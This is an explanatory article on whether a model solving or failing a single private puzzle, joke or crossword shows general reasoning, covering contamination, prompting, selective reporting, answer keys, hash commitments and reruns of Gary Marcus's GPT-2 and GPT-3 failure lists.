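# Claims that AI has solved "bulletproof" unpublished puzzles and jokes, and how much they show about general reasoning

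## What these claims say and what one solved question can show

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text in reply to text. Since about 2020 people have tried these models on trick questions, puzzles and jokes, and some have announced the results as news about whether machines can reason. A *challenge claim* is any public statement that a model has solved, or that no model can solve, a particular puzzle, question or joke. A puzzle's author may also call it *bulletproof*, a boast with no technical definition, believing that a model cannot answer it from memory or by a shortcut.

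Usually, someone keeps a question private and tries it on one model after another, then makes it public when a new model finally gets it right. The journalist Kelsey Piper did this in April 2025 with a chess problem. According to the blog post *Question the Premise* (2025), Piper would show a model a complicated position from the middle of a game with the words "mate in one", which ask for a single move that wins on the spot, although the position contained no such move. OpenAI's o4-mini-high passed after about seven minutes, and Piper revealed the test, writing that it "gets at the core of AI's potential and limitations". That month, readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News traded candidates for similar tests in *Share your AI prompt that stumps every model*. More recently, *Testing LLMs on undergraduate music theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an exam of a kind that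 had pushed earlier models to their limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on it.

London (2024), in *This is the BEST prompt*, gives a more light-hearted but more instructive example, a puzzle about a horse race. Three trainers enter three horses each, and the winning horse earns its trainer 9 points, the runner-up 8, and so on down to 1 for the last of the nine. The trainers tie. One of Harry's horses comes last, two of Kate's need a photograph to separate them, and Kate's third horse is further back. The task is to work out where each horse finished. Bing Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini Advanced all failed, and London jokingly declared the puzzle "the new Turing test". Four days later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered it correctly. In June, Claude 3 Opus and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got it wrong on the identical prompt.

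### Why the same question can get different answers

Developers first pre-train a language model. As OpenAI describes it, they show the model a wide range of text and have it predict the next word in a huge number of sequences. Post-training then makes the model safer and more usable. When someone asks the finished model a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

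The software doesn't have to pick the most likely token. According to *Probabilistic Chatting*, an introduction to the subject by the software firm SEP, a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two attempts at the same riddle can therefore differ at an early word and end in different answers. London had set the temperature to zero, which should remove that randomness, but still got a right answer in March and a wrong one in June. London guessed that Anthropic had changed some part of the service around the model.

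Evaluators can measure this kind of inconsistency. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a statistical guide to AI testing. Its summary, *New Report*, compares two tasks: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. Their results on individual table problems were fairly consistent from one run to the next, but varied more on individual logic problems. Asking one question from each task only once would not reveal this difference.

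### Three conclusions from one right answer

People draw three different conclusions from a story like London's:

- a model can answer this question;
- models can answer questions of this kind;
- models reason in general.

A single valid success shows that a model can answer this question. If the racehorse puzzle has one solution and Claude 3 Opus produced it without help, then the claim that no model can answer it is false, despite the failures in June. Those failures show only that a model may not succeed every time on a question it can answer.

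One question is a very small sample for judging how a model handles similar questions, and it is unclear which questions count as similar. The racehorse puzzle is a puzzle about ties, an arithmetic word problem, and a puzzle in which an everyday detail hides a clue (a photo finish means neighbouring places). A model might do well on one of these types and badly on another. NIST separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the score a model would get across the wider universe of similar questions. With one question and one try, benchmark accuracy is either 0 or 100%, and generalized accuracy remains almost unknown.

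Professional test builders have this problem too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

The conclusion that "models reason in general" relies on an inference that works well with people. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly assumes that the pupil can also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. They treat each way of understanding a concept as a function *f*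 that sorts examples into valid and invalid, with *f\** as the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human *f* that agrees with *f\** on everything in *S* must be *f\** itself.

The guarantee covers only human misunderstandings. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would and still pass every question in *S*. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. Those models are now old, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current ones, but the guarantee still doesn't cover any model whose mistakes differ from ours.

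A small experiment shows how lopsided a skill can be. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards that were not in its training data. But it failed on a board one move away from completion, and it had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Random scrambling almost never produces a nearly finished board, so the model had trained on almost no easy ones.

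All 3,000 of those test boards would have qualified as unpublished questions. Bhatia's program handled only tile puzzles and is a poor stand-in for a commercial chatbot. Still, its success on hard, new boards did not mean it would solve easy ones, and it could be good at the puzzle despite making a blunder that a six-year-old would avoid.

The word "reasoning" makes it more tempting to infer general ability from one solved question. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), people naturally read such a term as if it described another person and infer a whole set of related abilities.

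### From the question to the announcement

An *answer key* is the answer or marking rule that a tester fixes before asking the model. For example, a teacher who wants to test a chatbot with a riddle about a ferry might first write down the solution, "eleven minutes", and decide to accept nothing else. Without an answer key, the teacher could easily accept "about ten minutes" from a favourite model.

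The key also determines what counts as a success. Claude 3 Opus gave the right finishing order for London's race, so it passes if the key contains only the order. But its working was poor. It confused places with points, gave Britney's horses the same three places that it gave Kate's one step later, and never checked the case in which Kate's pair came fourth and fifth, which a proper solution has to exclude. London called the arithmetic "slightly spotty" and thought the model seemed to have reasoned the problem through, but a stricter marker could have failed it.

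*Contamination* is the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training data. If the teacher put the ferry riddle and its solution on a class website in 2023, and a developer later collected that page for training, the chatbot may just be repeating the teacher's solution.

*Elicitation* means everything about how a tester asks that affects the answer, including wording, examples, hints, tools and thinking time. A teacher who types only the riddle into one chatbot, but adds "careful, there's a trick" for another, has given them different tests. *Musical riddles in a world after LLMs* (2026) reports that chatbots struggled with its self-written riddles when they got no hints, which leaves open how they would do with hints. Tools matter as much. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026) asks the solver to cover a board of numbered hexagons with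 a chain of paths that each sum to 20. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote a computer program and returned a valid solution. ChatGPT gave up, and the puzzle's author suspected that it had run out of time on a limited subscription. Neither result shows much about whether a model can work through the maze in words.

*Selection* is the choice of which questions, models, attempts or results to report, when that choice depends on how they turned out. The teacher writes twenty riddles, the chatbot solves nineteen, and the teacher posts the twentieth as proof that AI cannot think. *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, a paper about one problem in group theory, a branch of algebra, is unusually open about selection. Its abstract says the problem came from a search through more than 300, few of which consistently produced comparable failures. A post about a single question that stumped a model need not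 mention any such search. Selection can also favour the models, as when Piper revealed the chess test because a model had passed it.

A *systematic evaluation* is a test with many questions, whose organisers fix the rules in advance and report every result. The teacher could write fifty riddles with a key for each, put every riddle to four chatbots five times in the same words, and publish all thousand answers. A systematic evaluation can still keep its material secret. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI runs a benchmark on a board game it does not name. Software generates positions from random games and keeps those with a single best move. A reply with no valid move scores zero, and an illegal move counts as wrong. Epoch AI also maintains FrontierMath, which includes several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark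 Performance* reported that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

### What "never published" rules out

Keeping a question unpublished addresses only one of these problems, exact contamination, and doesn't always fully prevent it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information that users provide among the sources for its models. If an author has been typing an unpublished puzzle into chatbots for two years, it may already be in a model's training data.

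Keeping a question unpublished also doesn't keep similar questions out of a model's training data. *Soft contamination* is the presence in that data of paraphrases or close relatives of a test question, but not its exact text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found paraphrases or close relatives of at least 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and of every problem in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

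London's puzzle is also related to a famous one, the three-by-three magic square. Each horse's place and points add up to ten, so three horses with 15 points between them also have places that sum to 15. The solver therefore has to split the numbers 1 to 9 into three groups of three with equal sums. The rows of the classic magic square, 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, do this, and they match the finishing places of Britney's, Harry's and Kate's horses. Even if the story about the trainers was new, the grouping is centuries old. Claude 3 Opus didn't mention the square in its printed steps, and nobody can tell from the answer whether the square helped.

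Secrecy doesn't address the other problems. An unpublished riddle can still have a wrong answer key, and its owner can give a hint to one model but not another, or report that riddle and leave out nineteen less interesting ones.

### How far one answer should move an opinion

The *likelihood ratio* expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

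likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the evidence, H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses, and the vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the earlier odds on H₁ against H₂ by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after seeing the evidence. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

If H₁ is "some model can answer this question" and H₂ is "no model can", a valid right answer is impossible under H₂, so the ratio has no upper limit and one such answer settles the question. If H₁ is instead "the model reasons in general" and H₂ is "the model has learned a family of puzzles that happens to include this one", both make a right answer likely, and the ratio falls towards 1. A single wrong answer is also weak evidence, because a capable but inconsistent model will produce some. Strictly, E is the fact that an announcement reached the reader, so its probability also depends on how many people tried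 puzzles without reporting the results, and how many puzzles they tried. This makes the actual probabilities hard to estimate.

Experimenters can raise the ratio by designing a test that the rival explanation would fail. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans had been reading questioners' expressions, since the horse failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Piper's chess test would benefit from a similar control. A model that replies "there is no mate" whenever it fails to find one would pass the current test, but adding positions that do have a mate in one would expose it.

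All of this concerns the strength of one kind of evidence and leaves open how capable the models are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is criticizing a method when it describes judging a model by a few questions as "neither very scalable nor scientific". There is far better evidence for the ability of current models. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for more than half a century (Scientific American, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has passed several independent computer checks (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Nobody had a solution to either problem that could have leaked into the training data.

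Much more modest tasks provide supporting evidence. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports signs of abstraction based on meaning when models work with constructed languages. Those tasks were difficult for the same models despite their strong scores on established reasoning benchmarks, and the paper's preferred explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks do not measure what people think they measure.

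## Test questions that individual users keep to themselves

Kelsey Piper revealed the chess test once a model had passed it, but many people never publish theirs. On 24 April 2025 a programmer asked Hacker News readers for prompts that no model could yet answer, hoping to collect them in a shared database and try some on models newly added to the coding tool Kilo Code. One reply in *Ask HN* (2025) began "No, please don't." Its writer wanted to keep a few questions private for judging new models, because well-known benchmarks could leak into training data. Another user refused for the same reason and cited FizzBuzz, a simple exercise that employers once used to screen out applicants who couldn't program. Now everyone prepares for it, so a right answer may only mean that the applicant has memorised the solution.

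Others saw little point in secrecy. One user argued that if a developer can easily train a model to pass a prompt, the prompt probably doesn't expose any general weakness. Another asked who would bother to tune a model for the informal tests of random forum users. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern cited the famous question of how many Rs are in "strawberry". Gwern argued that a single training example would have let a model memorise the answer, yet models kept getting it wrong for most of the next year and a half, through dozens of updates. If anything, Gwern added, OpenAI had probably filtered such examples out. This is some evidence that developers don't rush to patch viral questions, but the argument assumes that a model will memorise an answer it has seen once, which isn't guaranteed.

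### What outsiders can and can't check

Outsiders can't check whether a secret question has only one answer, whether its owner has the right answer, or how the owner worded it. Publishing the question would let them check, but it would also let developers train models on it.

The thread shows how much other people can find out about a test question once it is shared. One user offered "Tell me about the Marathon crater", a place that doesn't exist, and said that even a two-year-old would correctly answer "I don't know", while a language model would invent something. When other users tried it, GPT-4o described the crater's discovery on Mars, but o4-mini-high found no crater of that name. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed when one user asked about the crater and failed when another asked when it was discovered. Web search also helped chatbots to pass. Another user pointed out that a real Marathon Valley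 lies on the rim of a Martian crater, so a model that mentions Mars isn't making everything up. If the prompt had stayed private, its owner could have gone on believing that language models in general fail it.

Another contributor said that no model had yet answered "How much wood would a woodchuck chuck if a woodchuck could chuck wood?" with the rest of the tongue twister. Users replied that GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a locally run model had done so.

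Gwern publishes everything in *LLM Challenge* instead of keeping the test secret. The task, which Kirill Igumenshchev devised, is to write a sentence using only words that appear in no translation of the Bible. Gwern has tested models from late 2024 up to GPT-6 Astra and sorted their sentences by hand into valid, questionable and bad. "Koalas metabolize eucalyptus" is valid. Publishing a few answers is less likely to spoil a task that has countless valid ones, but it still could. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro both wrote "Myeloperoxidase chlorinates tyrosines". The newer model might have learned this sentence from the web, or the two related models might tend towards the same words.

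Readers can also see that the marking is inconsistent. A sentence of made-up words from o3-pro is listed as valid, but similar attempts by GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro are listed as bad. Readers would see none of this if they were told only that a model had passed a secret test.

### How an unpublished question gets out

A private question can most obviously leak through the chatbot itself. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on the companies' servers, so anyone who says that a question stumps every model must have sent it to all three companies. Developers offer settings that keep conversations out of training, and usually exclude business accounts by default, but users can't check that a company follows its own rules. It is also easy to overlook that pressing the thumbs-down button can send the developer the whole conversation, sometimes even if the user has opted out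 of training. A tester is especially likely to press it when a model gets a favourite puzzle wrong, perhaps after typing in the right answer.

People also publish conversations by accident. The programmer Simon Willison noted that in August 2025 OpenAI removed an option that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable, because many users had unintentionally exposed private chats.

A model with web search can also use pages it wasn't trained on. A user in *Ask HN* recalled a blogger who had asked ChatGPT to identify a half-remembered book. ChatGPT invented one, and the blogger quoted its description in a post. When people later asked ChatGPT for a similar book, it found the post and repeated the description word for word.

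Sometimes an author gradually reveals a private test by writing about it. Derek James built a text adventure with ten rooms and three keys as a personal benchmark. Its hardest puzzle is a rotating room that the player controls with a crank in another room. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, links to three earlier articles on the subject, published between April and July 2026. A public description of the rotating-room puzzle could help a model that had read it, even if the description left out the solution.

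The surest way to keep a test question private is to run the model on one's own computer with the network disconnected. One user in the Hacker News thread ran Google's Gemma 3 locally and asked it to unscramble "MOONSTARER", and it correctly answered "astronomer". But this works only for models that developers let people download, and the largest of those don't fit on an ordinary computer.

### Sealing a question before the test

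An author can prove that a question existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a string of fixed length, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string, or to recover an unknown text from its string except by guessing. The teacher with the ferry riddle could use one like this:

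1. Write down the question *q*, the answer key *a* and a long random string *r*.
2. Compute *c* = SHA-256(*q* ‖ *a* ‖ *r*), where ‖ means joining the texts end to end, and post *c* in public.
3. Put the riddle to the models.
4. Publish *q*, *a* and *r*, so that anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the teacher didn't change the riddle or the key after seeing the replies.

The random string prevents guessing. If the teacher published the riddle and a hash of "eleven minutes" without it, a reader could hash "one minute", "two minutes" and so on until one matched.

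Cryptographers call the posted string a commitment. It keeps the teacher from changing the answer key later, but it doesn't ensure that the key is correct or prevent selective reporting. The teacher could post twenty commitments and reveal only the riddle that the chatbot failed. Numbering the commitments and promising to reveal all twenty riddles would help. The teacher should also commit to the exact prompt and the number of attempts each model will get, because the hash of a riddle doesn't show how many times a model tried it.

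A simpler option is to publish the question but seal the answer or leave it with someone trustworthy. Outsiders can then try the question, but one of them might post a solution.

### A joke with too many right answers

Keeping an answer secret is no use if nobody can agree on what the answer is. One Hacker News user liked to ask models, "What do you get when you cross a joke with a rhetorical question?" The question has the form of an old kind of joke ("What do you get when you cross a sheep with a kangaroo? A woolly jumper") but no punchline follows, because a rhetorical question expects no reply.

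The user added instructions to reason step by step and found some of the results "quite satisfying". Another user read one of them and objected that the model had found the answer, "A trick question", without noticing. Somebody else reported that Claude had replied "Nothing", and another user suggested "That look on your face, apparently". The person who had posted the joke then offered a charitable reading of the model's reply, in which the punchline was the audience's confusion.

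If "A trick question" is the only right answer, Claude got it wrong. But Claude's answer, "Nothing", could be a deadpan reply, or it could mean that Claude missed the joke and concluded that no such cross exists. A blank reply would arguably be best. Readers can find a reason to credit or reject almost any answer, depending on what they already think of the model. Under generous marking, a model that understands the joke and one that doesn't are about equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

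A tester could improve the test by choosing the acceptable answers beforehand and adding a companion question, such as "What do you get when you cross a joke with a recipe?" A model that answers "Nothing" to both has not shown that it understands what is special about a rhetorical question.

### Two jokes and a new model

*Progress in the artificial "comprehension" of humor* (2026), a blog post of 28 February, describes a better attempt. The blogger had kept two fairly subtle jokes for testing models and didn't want to send them to AI companies, which might train on them. The blogger could run mid-sized models at home on a laptop with 64 GB of memory until it was stolen. The blogger then sent the jokes to the cloud service of Ollama, a company whose software also runs models locally, relying on its statement that it didn't pass queries on to the models' developers. The blogger thought that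 the damage to Ollama's reputation if it were caught would deter it from doing so.

In one prompt, the blogger hinted at the answer by noting that the joke was current "in mid to late 2011" and asking for the physics behind it. The other prompt revealed less. To explain that joke, a model had to recognise a common scene from fiction, spot what the joke had changed, and work out why the change makes people laugh or groan. OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b failed on both, giving almost the same wrong answers as the smaller models phi4 and gemma3. The blogger then tried a recent model that the post calls "Gfm-5", probably the Chinese model GLM-5, and reported that it "nailed" the physics joke. Its answer to the other was "not great", but it identified the scene and the change and described the result as an unexpected or twist ending, which the blogger accepted as close enough.

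A stricter grader might disagree, since most jokes have an unexpected ending. The blogger had worked out a solution in advance for a coding question tried on the same day, but doesn't mention an answer key for the jokes. The blogger also doesn't give the number of attempts or include either joke in the post.

Still, the same person had tried these jokes on several models, and only the new one got this far, so the improvement may well be real. The physics prompt was private, but the joke had been going round since 2011. That September, physicists announced a measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos, later found to be mistaken, and jokes about it spread. If the joke was one of those, plenty of web pages explain it, and a larger model may simply have memorized more of them. Gwern similarly suspected that the Bible challenge might test knowledge more than reasoning, because GPT-4.5, a very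 large model that doesn't reason at length by default, did better on it than the reasoning model o3. Researchers have built much larger formal tests of joke understanding, and two jokes judged by one person can't show whether the new model improved in knowledge or in reasoning.

### Two crosswords in July 2026

Crosswords have clearer answers than jokes, but two crosswords led to opposite headlines two weeks apart. On 14 July, the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's newest model just solved a crossword with zero clues* called the result "a huge deal for the future of AI" and presented a simple crossword as a sign that AI could handle difficult real-life problems.

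Without clues, a solver has to find a set of words that fits using only the length of each entry and the squares where entries cross. This takes some skill, because one wrong word can make a later entry impossible and force the solver to go back. A short computer program with a word list can also do it, so it matters a great deal whether the model could write and run code. Many sets of words may fit the same empty grid, so a tester has to decide beforehand whether to accept any valid filling or only the setter's own.

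A model might also solve a simple grid but fail on a larger one. A user could find roughly where it starts to fail by testing it on several grids at each of several sizes and counting every attempt.

On 28 July, Gizmodo's Tom Hawking (2026) wrote in *I Gave the Hardest Cryptic Crossword I Could Find* that cryptic crosswords were "one area in which we eat the machines for breakfast". A cryptic clue combines a definition with wordplay. In "Wolfed peanut brittle, finally gluten-free! (3,2)", the definition is "wolfed". The solver removes N, the last letter of "gluten", from PEANUT ("finally gluten-free") and rearranges the remaining letters ("brittle") to make ATE UP.

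Hawking picked five clues from one puzzle by DA, a notoriously difficult Australian setter, and gave them to ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 5 and a chatbot called Oreate. They scored 27, 7 and 21 out of 50, respectively. Hawking had solved four of the clues and scored 40. Hawking was the only human in the comparison and had co-founded a blog about that crossword.

Hawking freely admitted that the scores were "entirely arbitrary". Claude got 5 out of 10 for EAT UP, a wrong answer, but only 2 for AT INTERVALS, a correct answer, because it took a long time and still needed the wordplay explained. Hawking's own score was ten points per solved clue. Claude's total was 7, so it scored nothing on the last three clues. Hawking wrote that Claude had "wanted money", which suggests it had reached a usage limit. Anthropic also already had a stronger model, Fable 5. The chatbots had to solve each clue without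 the letters from crossing answers that someone filling in the newspaper grid would get.

The number of tries can matter just as much. *ChatGPT vs a cryptic crossword* tested an early version of ChatGPT on a puzzle that an experienced solver had described as "very gentle". The chatbot got a clue wrong, and its reasoning made no sense. When the tester pressed "try again", it gave the correct answer, MANTRA.

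Larger tests are more informative. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that the models of the time did two to three times as well on cryptic clues as the best previously reported results. With a search algorithm to help fit the answers together, the models reached 93% accuracy on New York Times crosswords, which are not cryptic.

By October 2026 a program had also beaten the experts at cryptic crosswords. PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026) reported that Darmok, which Siddhartha Chatterjee created for these puzzles, had outperformed every human competitor at the Times Crossword Championship. A year earlier it had solved two of the three semi-final puzzles in seven minutes and stopped on the third with one clue left. The clue that decided the 2026 final was "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)". A trap is a SNARE, and removing the bottom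 stroke of the E leaves SNARF, which means to wolf down food. Three of the leading finalists got it wrong. The winner, Liam Hughes, and Darmok both got it right, and Darmok finished faster.

Darmok is a specialized system, so its win doesn't show that the chatbots Hawking tried could have done the same. But Hawking's conclusion was about machines in general, and Darmok's win disproved it less than three months later.

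### What private questions are good for

A private test question can be useful to its owner even if it would be poor evidence for a public announcement. It takes a few minutes to run, developers can't easily tune a model to a question they have never seen, and the owner can choose something that matters to them. One user in *Ask HN*, who mostly searched the web for films, tested whether chatbots could do this instead by asking them to identify *Defense Play*, an obscure 1988 film in which some children get hold of a small military helicopter. Google found it straight away, but until at least late 2024 no model that the user tried could do so consistently. The user admitted to not "being super scientific", but an informal test is enough for deciding where to look up films.

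A user who keeps a test question private can still change it without noticing. One user couldn't get ChatGPT to name an old comedy in which a customer keeps saying "Kumquats!", and found it through Google instead. When the user asked ChatGPT again, it correctly named *It's a Gift* on the first try. The user wondered whether the second prompt had been more precise because the scene was now fresh in memory.

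Some organisations use the same idea on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* withholds the name of its game, and First Proof, which Castelvecchi (2026) covers in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, uses previously unseen mathematics problems. The search company Kagi's approach is the closest to that of individuals who keep their own test questions. Kagi wants models for its search features that can correct their own logical mistakes, so it maintains a set of unpublished tasks, which numbered 116 at the last revision in February 2026. Models can't search the web or run code during the test, and Kagi changes the tasks over time, mostly making them harder.

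Kagi publishes scores for more than a hundred models. Anthropic's Fable 5 leads with 91.4%, only three tasks ahead of its nearest rivals. GLM-5 scored 75.0% when it reasoned at length before answering and 51.7% when it didn't. Somebody trying a single puzzle on a website could easily miss that difference.

Kagi also publishes a few sample questions. One asks whether 3.11 is larger than 3.9 when compared using Python's mathematics libraries. The mention of Python is a distraction, because version 3.11 of the language is newer than version 3.9, and only 48% of answers were right. Another asks what HIGB becomes on a French AZERTY keyboard if HEART becomes JRSTY. The answer is JOHN, found by moving each letter one key to the right. That rule turns HEART into JRSTY on an English QWERTY keyboard, but into JRZTY on AZERTY, where Z is to the right of A. The mismatch may be a deliberate trap or a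 slip, and it doesn't affect the answer, but nobody outside Kagi can check its secret tasks for similar oddities.

Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 67.6%, which matches 75 of 111 tasks but no whole number out of 116. Several other older models' scores also fit 111, so Kagi seems to have tested these models on an earlier list. Kagi still has a good reason to keep replacing tasks. Many of the models run on other companies' computers, so Kagi sends its secret questions to those companies whenever it tests one of these models.

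## Gary Marcus's lists of failures and the reruns on later models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, published the best-known informal questions for language models together with the models' wrong answers, so anyone could try the questions on the next model.

Marcus's first list appeared in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. GPT-2 was an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It continued whatever text a user typed instead of answering questions like a chatbot, so Marcus wrote openings with an obvious ending. One opening described four plates with one cookie on each, and GPT-2 gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". In another, a water bottle broke and all the water came out, and GPT-2 wrote that "roughly 6-8 drops of beer" remained.

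Marcus reported successes too. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and also gave the right languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five smaller places, which presumably appear less often in the training data, and GPT-2 was right only about Figueres, in Spain. It answered Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton.

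The answers also varied widely between attempts. In three tries at one short text about a man from Delphi, GPT-2 gave three different answers for his most likely language: Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. So a reader can't tell whether a printed failure was typical. Marcus noticed the same problem in praise for the model. The Economist had published an interview with GPT-2 and, for every answer it printed, left out four that were less coherent or less funny.

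Marcus drew a very broad conclusion from these failures. GPT-2 had been a test of the idea that a system can acquire intelligence from experience with almost nothing built in, Marcus wrote, "and so far it has failed". It was time to "consider investing in different approaches".

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* tried Marcus's examples on GPT-3 and reported that it handled all of them well. Gwern had already run a more thorough version of the test with the same result.

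### Six new failures and 157 tests

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a second list in their MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. The article printed six failures. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. GPT-3's continuation of a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended with the founding of the "Cremation Association of North America".

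The article linked to a full record of the tests. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt the game handled reasonably and kept no record of those.

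GPT-3's answers also depended on the software's settings. Summers-Stay ran almost every prompt twice, once at temperature zero and once with more randomness. The answer about sawing the door came from temperature zero. With more randomness, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. On the lemonade prompt, the failure came with more randomness. At temperature zero, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also accepted. The magazine article left out both of the accepted answers.

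### Alexander's rerun in June 2022

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had predicted that the silly mistakes of the image generator DALL-E 2 would soon disappear. After some readers disagreed, he defended the prediction in the post *My Bet* by trying Marcus's old prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. He used nine failures from the GPT-2 list and the six from the magazine. The table shows some of the results.

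| Situation in the prompt | Earlier answer | Answer in June 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies (GPT-2) | Three | Right |
| Growing up in Hamburg and speaking a language fluently | English (GPT-2) | German, "but I am not a native speaker" | Right |
| All the water leaves a broken bottle | A few drops of beer remain (GPT-2) | A third of a litre remains | Wrong |
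| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Right |
| A table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Remove the table's legs | Right |
| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court (GPT-3) | Wears it, admits that this is unsuitable and hopes for leniency | Half |

Alexander gave the new model between five and seven out of nine on the first list, depending on how strict the marking was, and 4.5 out of six on the second. His marking was sometimes generous. For example, he accepted an answer saying that someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent German because it named the expected language, although such a person would normally be a native speaker.

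The score on the first list is stronger evidence of improvement than the score on the second. Alexander chose prompts that an earlier model had failed, and a model whose answers vary between tries will get some of its old failures right by luck. If the new GPT-3 was no better than the old one and both handled half of all such prompts, the new one would still have got at least four of the six right about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the first list. GPT-2 had scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of Marcus's, and a model with that accuracy would get five or more of the nine right only about 2% of the time. The benchmark's questions were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests real progress since GPT-2.

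### What rewording changed

Alexander thought the prompts were to blame for some of the remaining failures. In one prompt, a speaker leaves some keys in a pub at an army base and goes home, and the last sentence begins "My keys are now". The new GPT-3 completed it with "in my purse". Alexander marked this wrong but pointed out that people who say "now" in such a story often mean that the keys have moved. Alexander first reworded the prompt to be about where the keys would be the next morning, and GPT-3 completed it with "gone", which might well be true. Alexander then asked directly where the keys were, in a question-and-answer format, and the answer was that they were on the table in the bar.

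On the Trenton prompt, the new model still completed "I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and went on to describe a proud Latina who worked in law enforcement. Alexander argued this was a good guess, since Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English. When asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 answered "English".

Alexander's point about Trenton is convincing. Marcus wanted the most probable fact about a person, but GPT-3 was trained to continue a text plausibly, and the two can differ. The rewording removed the ambiguity. The keys example is weaker evidence, because Alexander tried three versions and stopped at the one that worked. A fairer comparison would have put all fifteen prompts into the same question format, including those GPT-3 had already got right, to see whether it now got any of those wrong.

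Marcus and Davis had expected this defence. In MIT Technology Review, they showed that GPT-3 could solve the grape juice problem if they first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are safe, and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as the only choices. With two choices, a random guess would be right half the time. They objected that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on such a model, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

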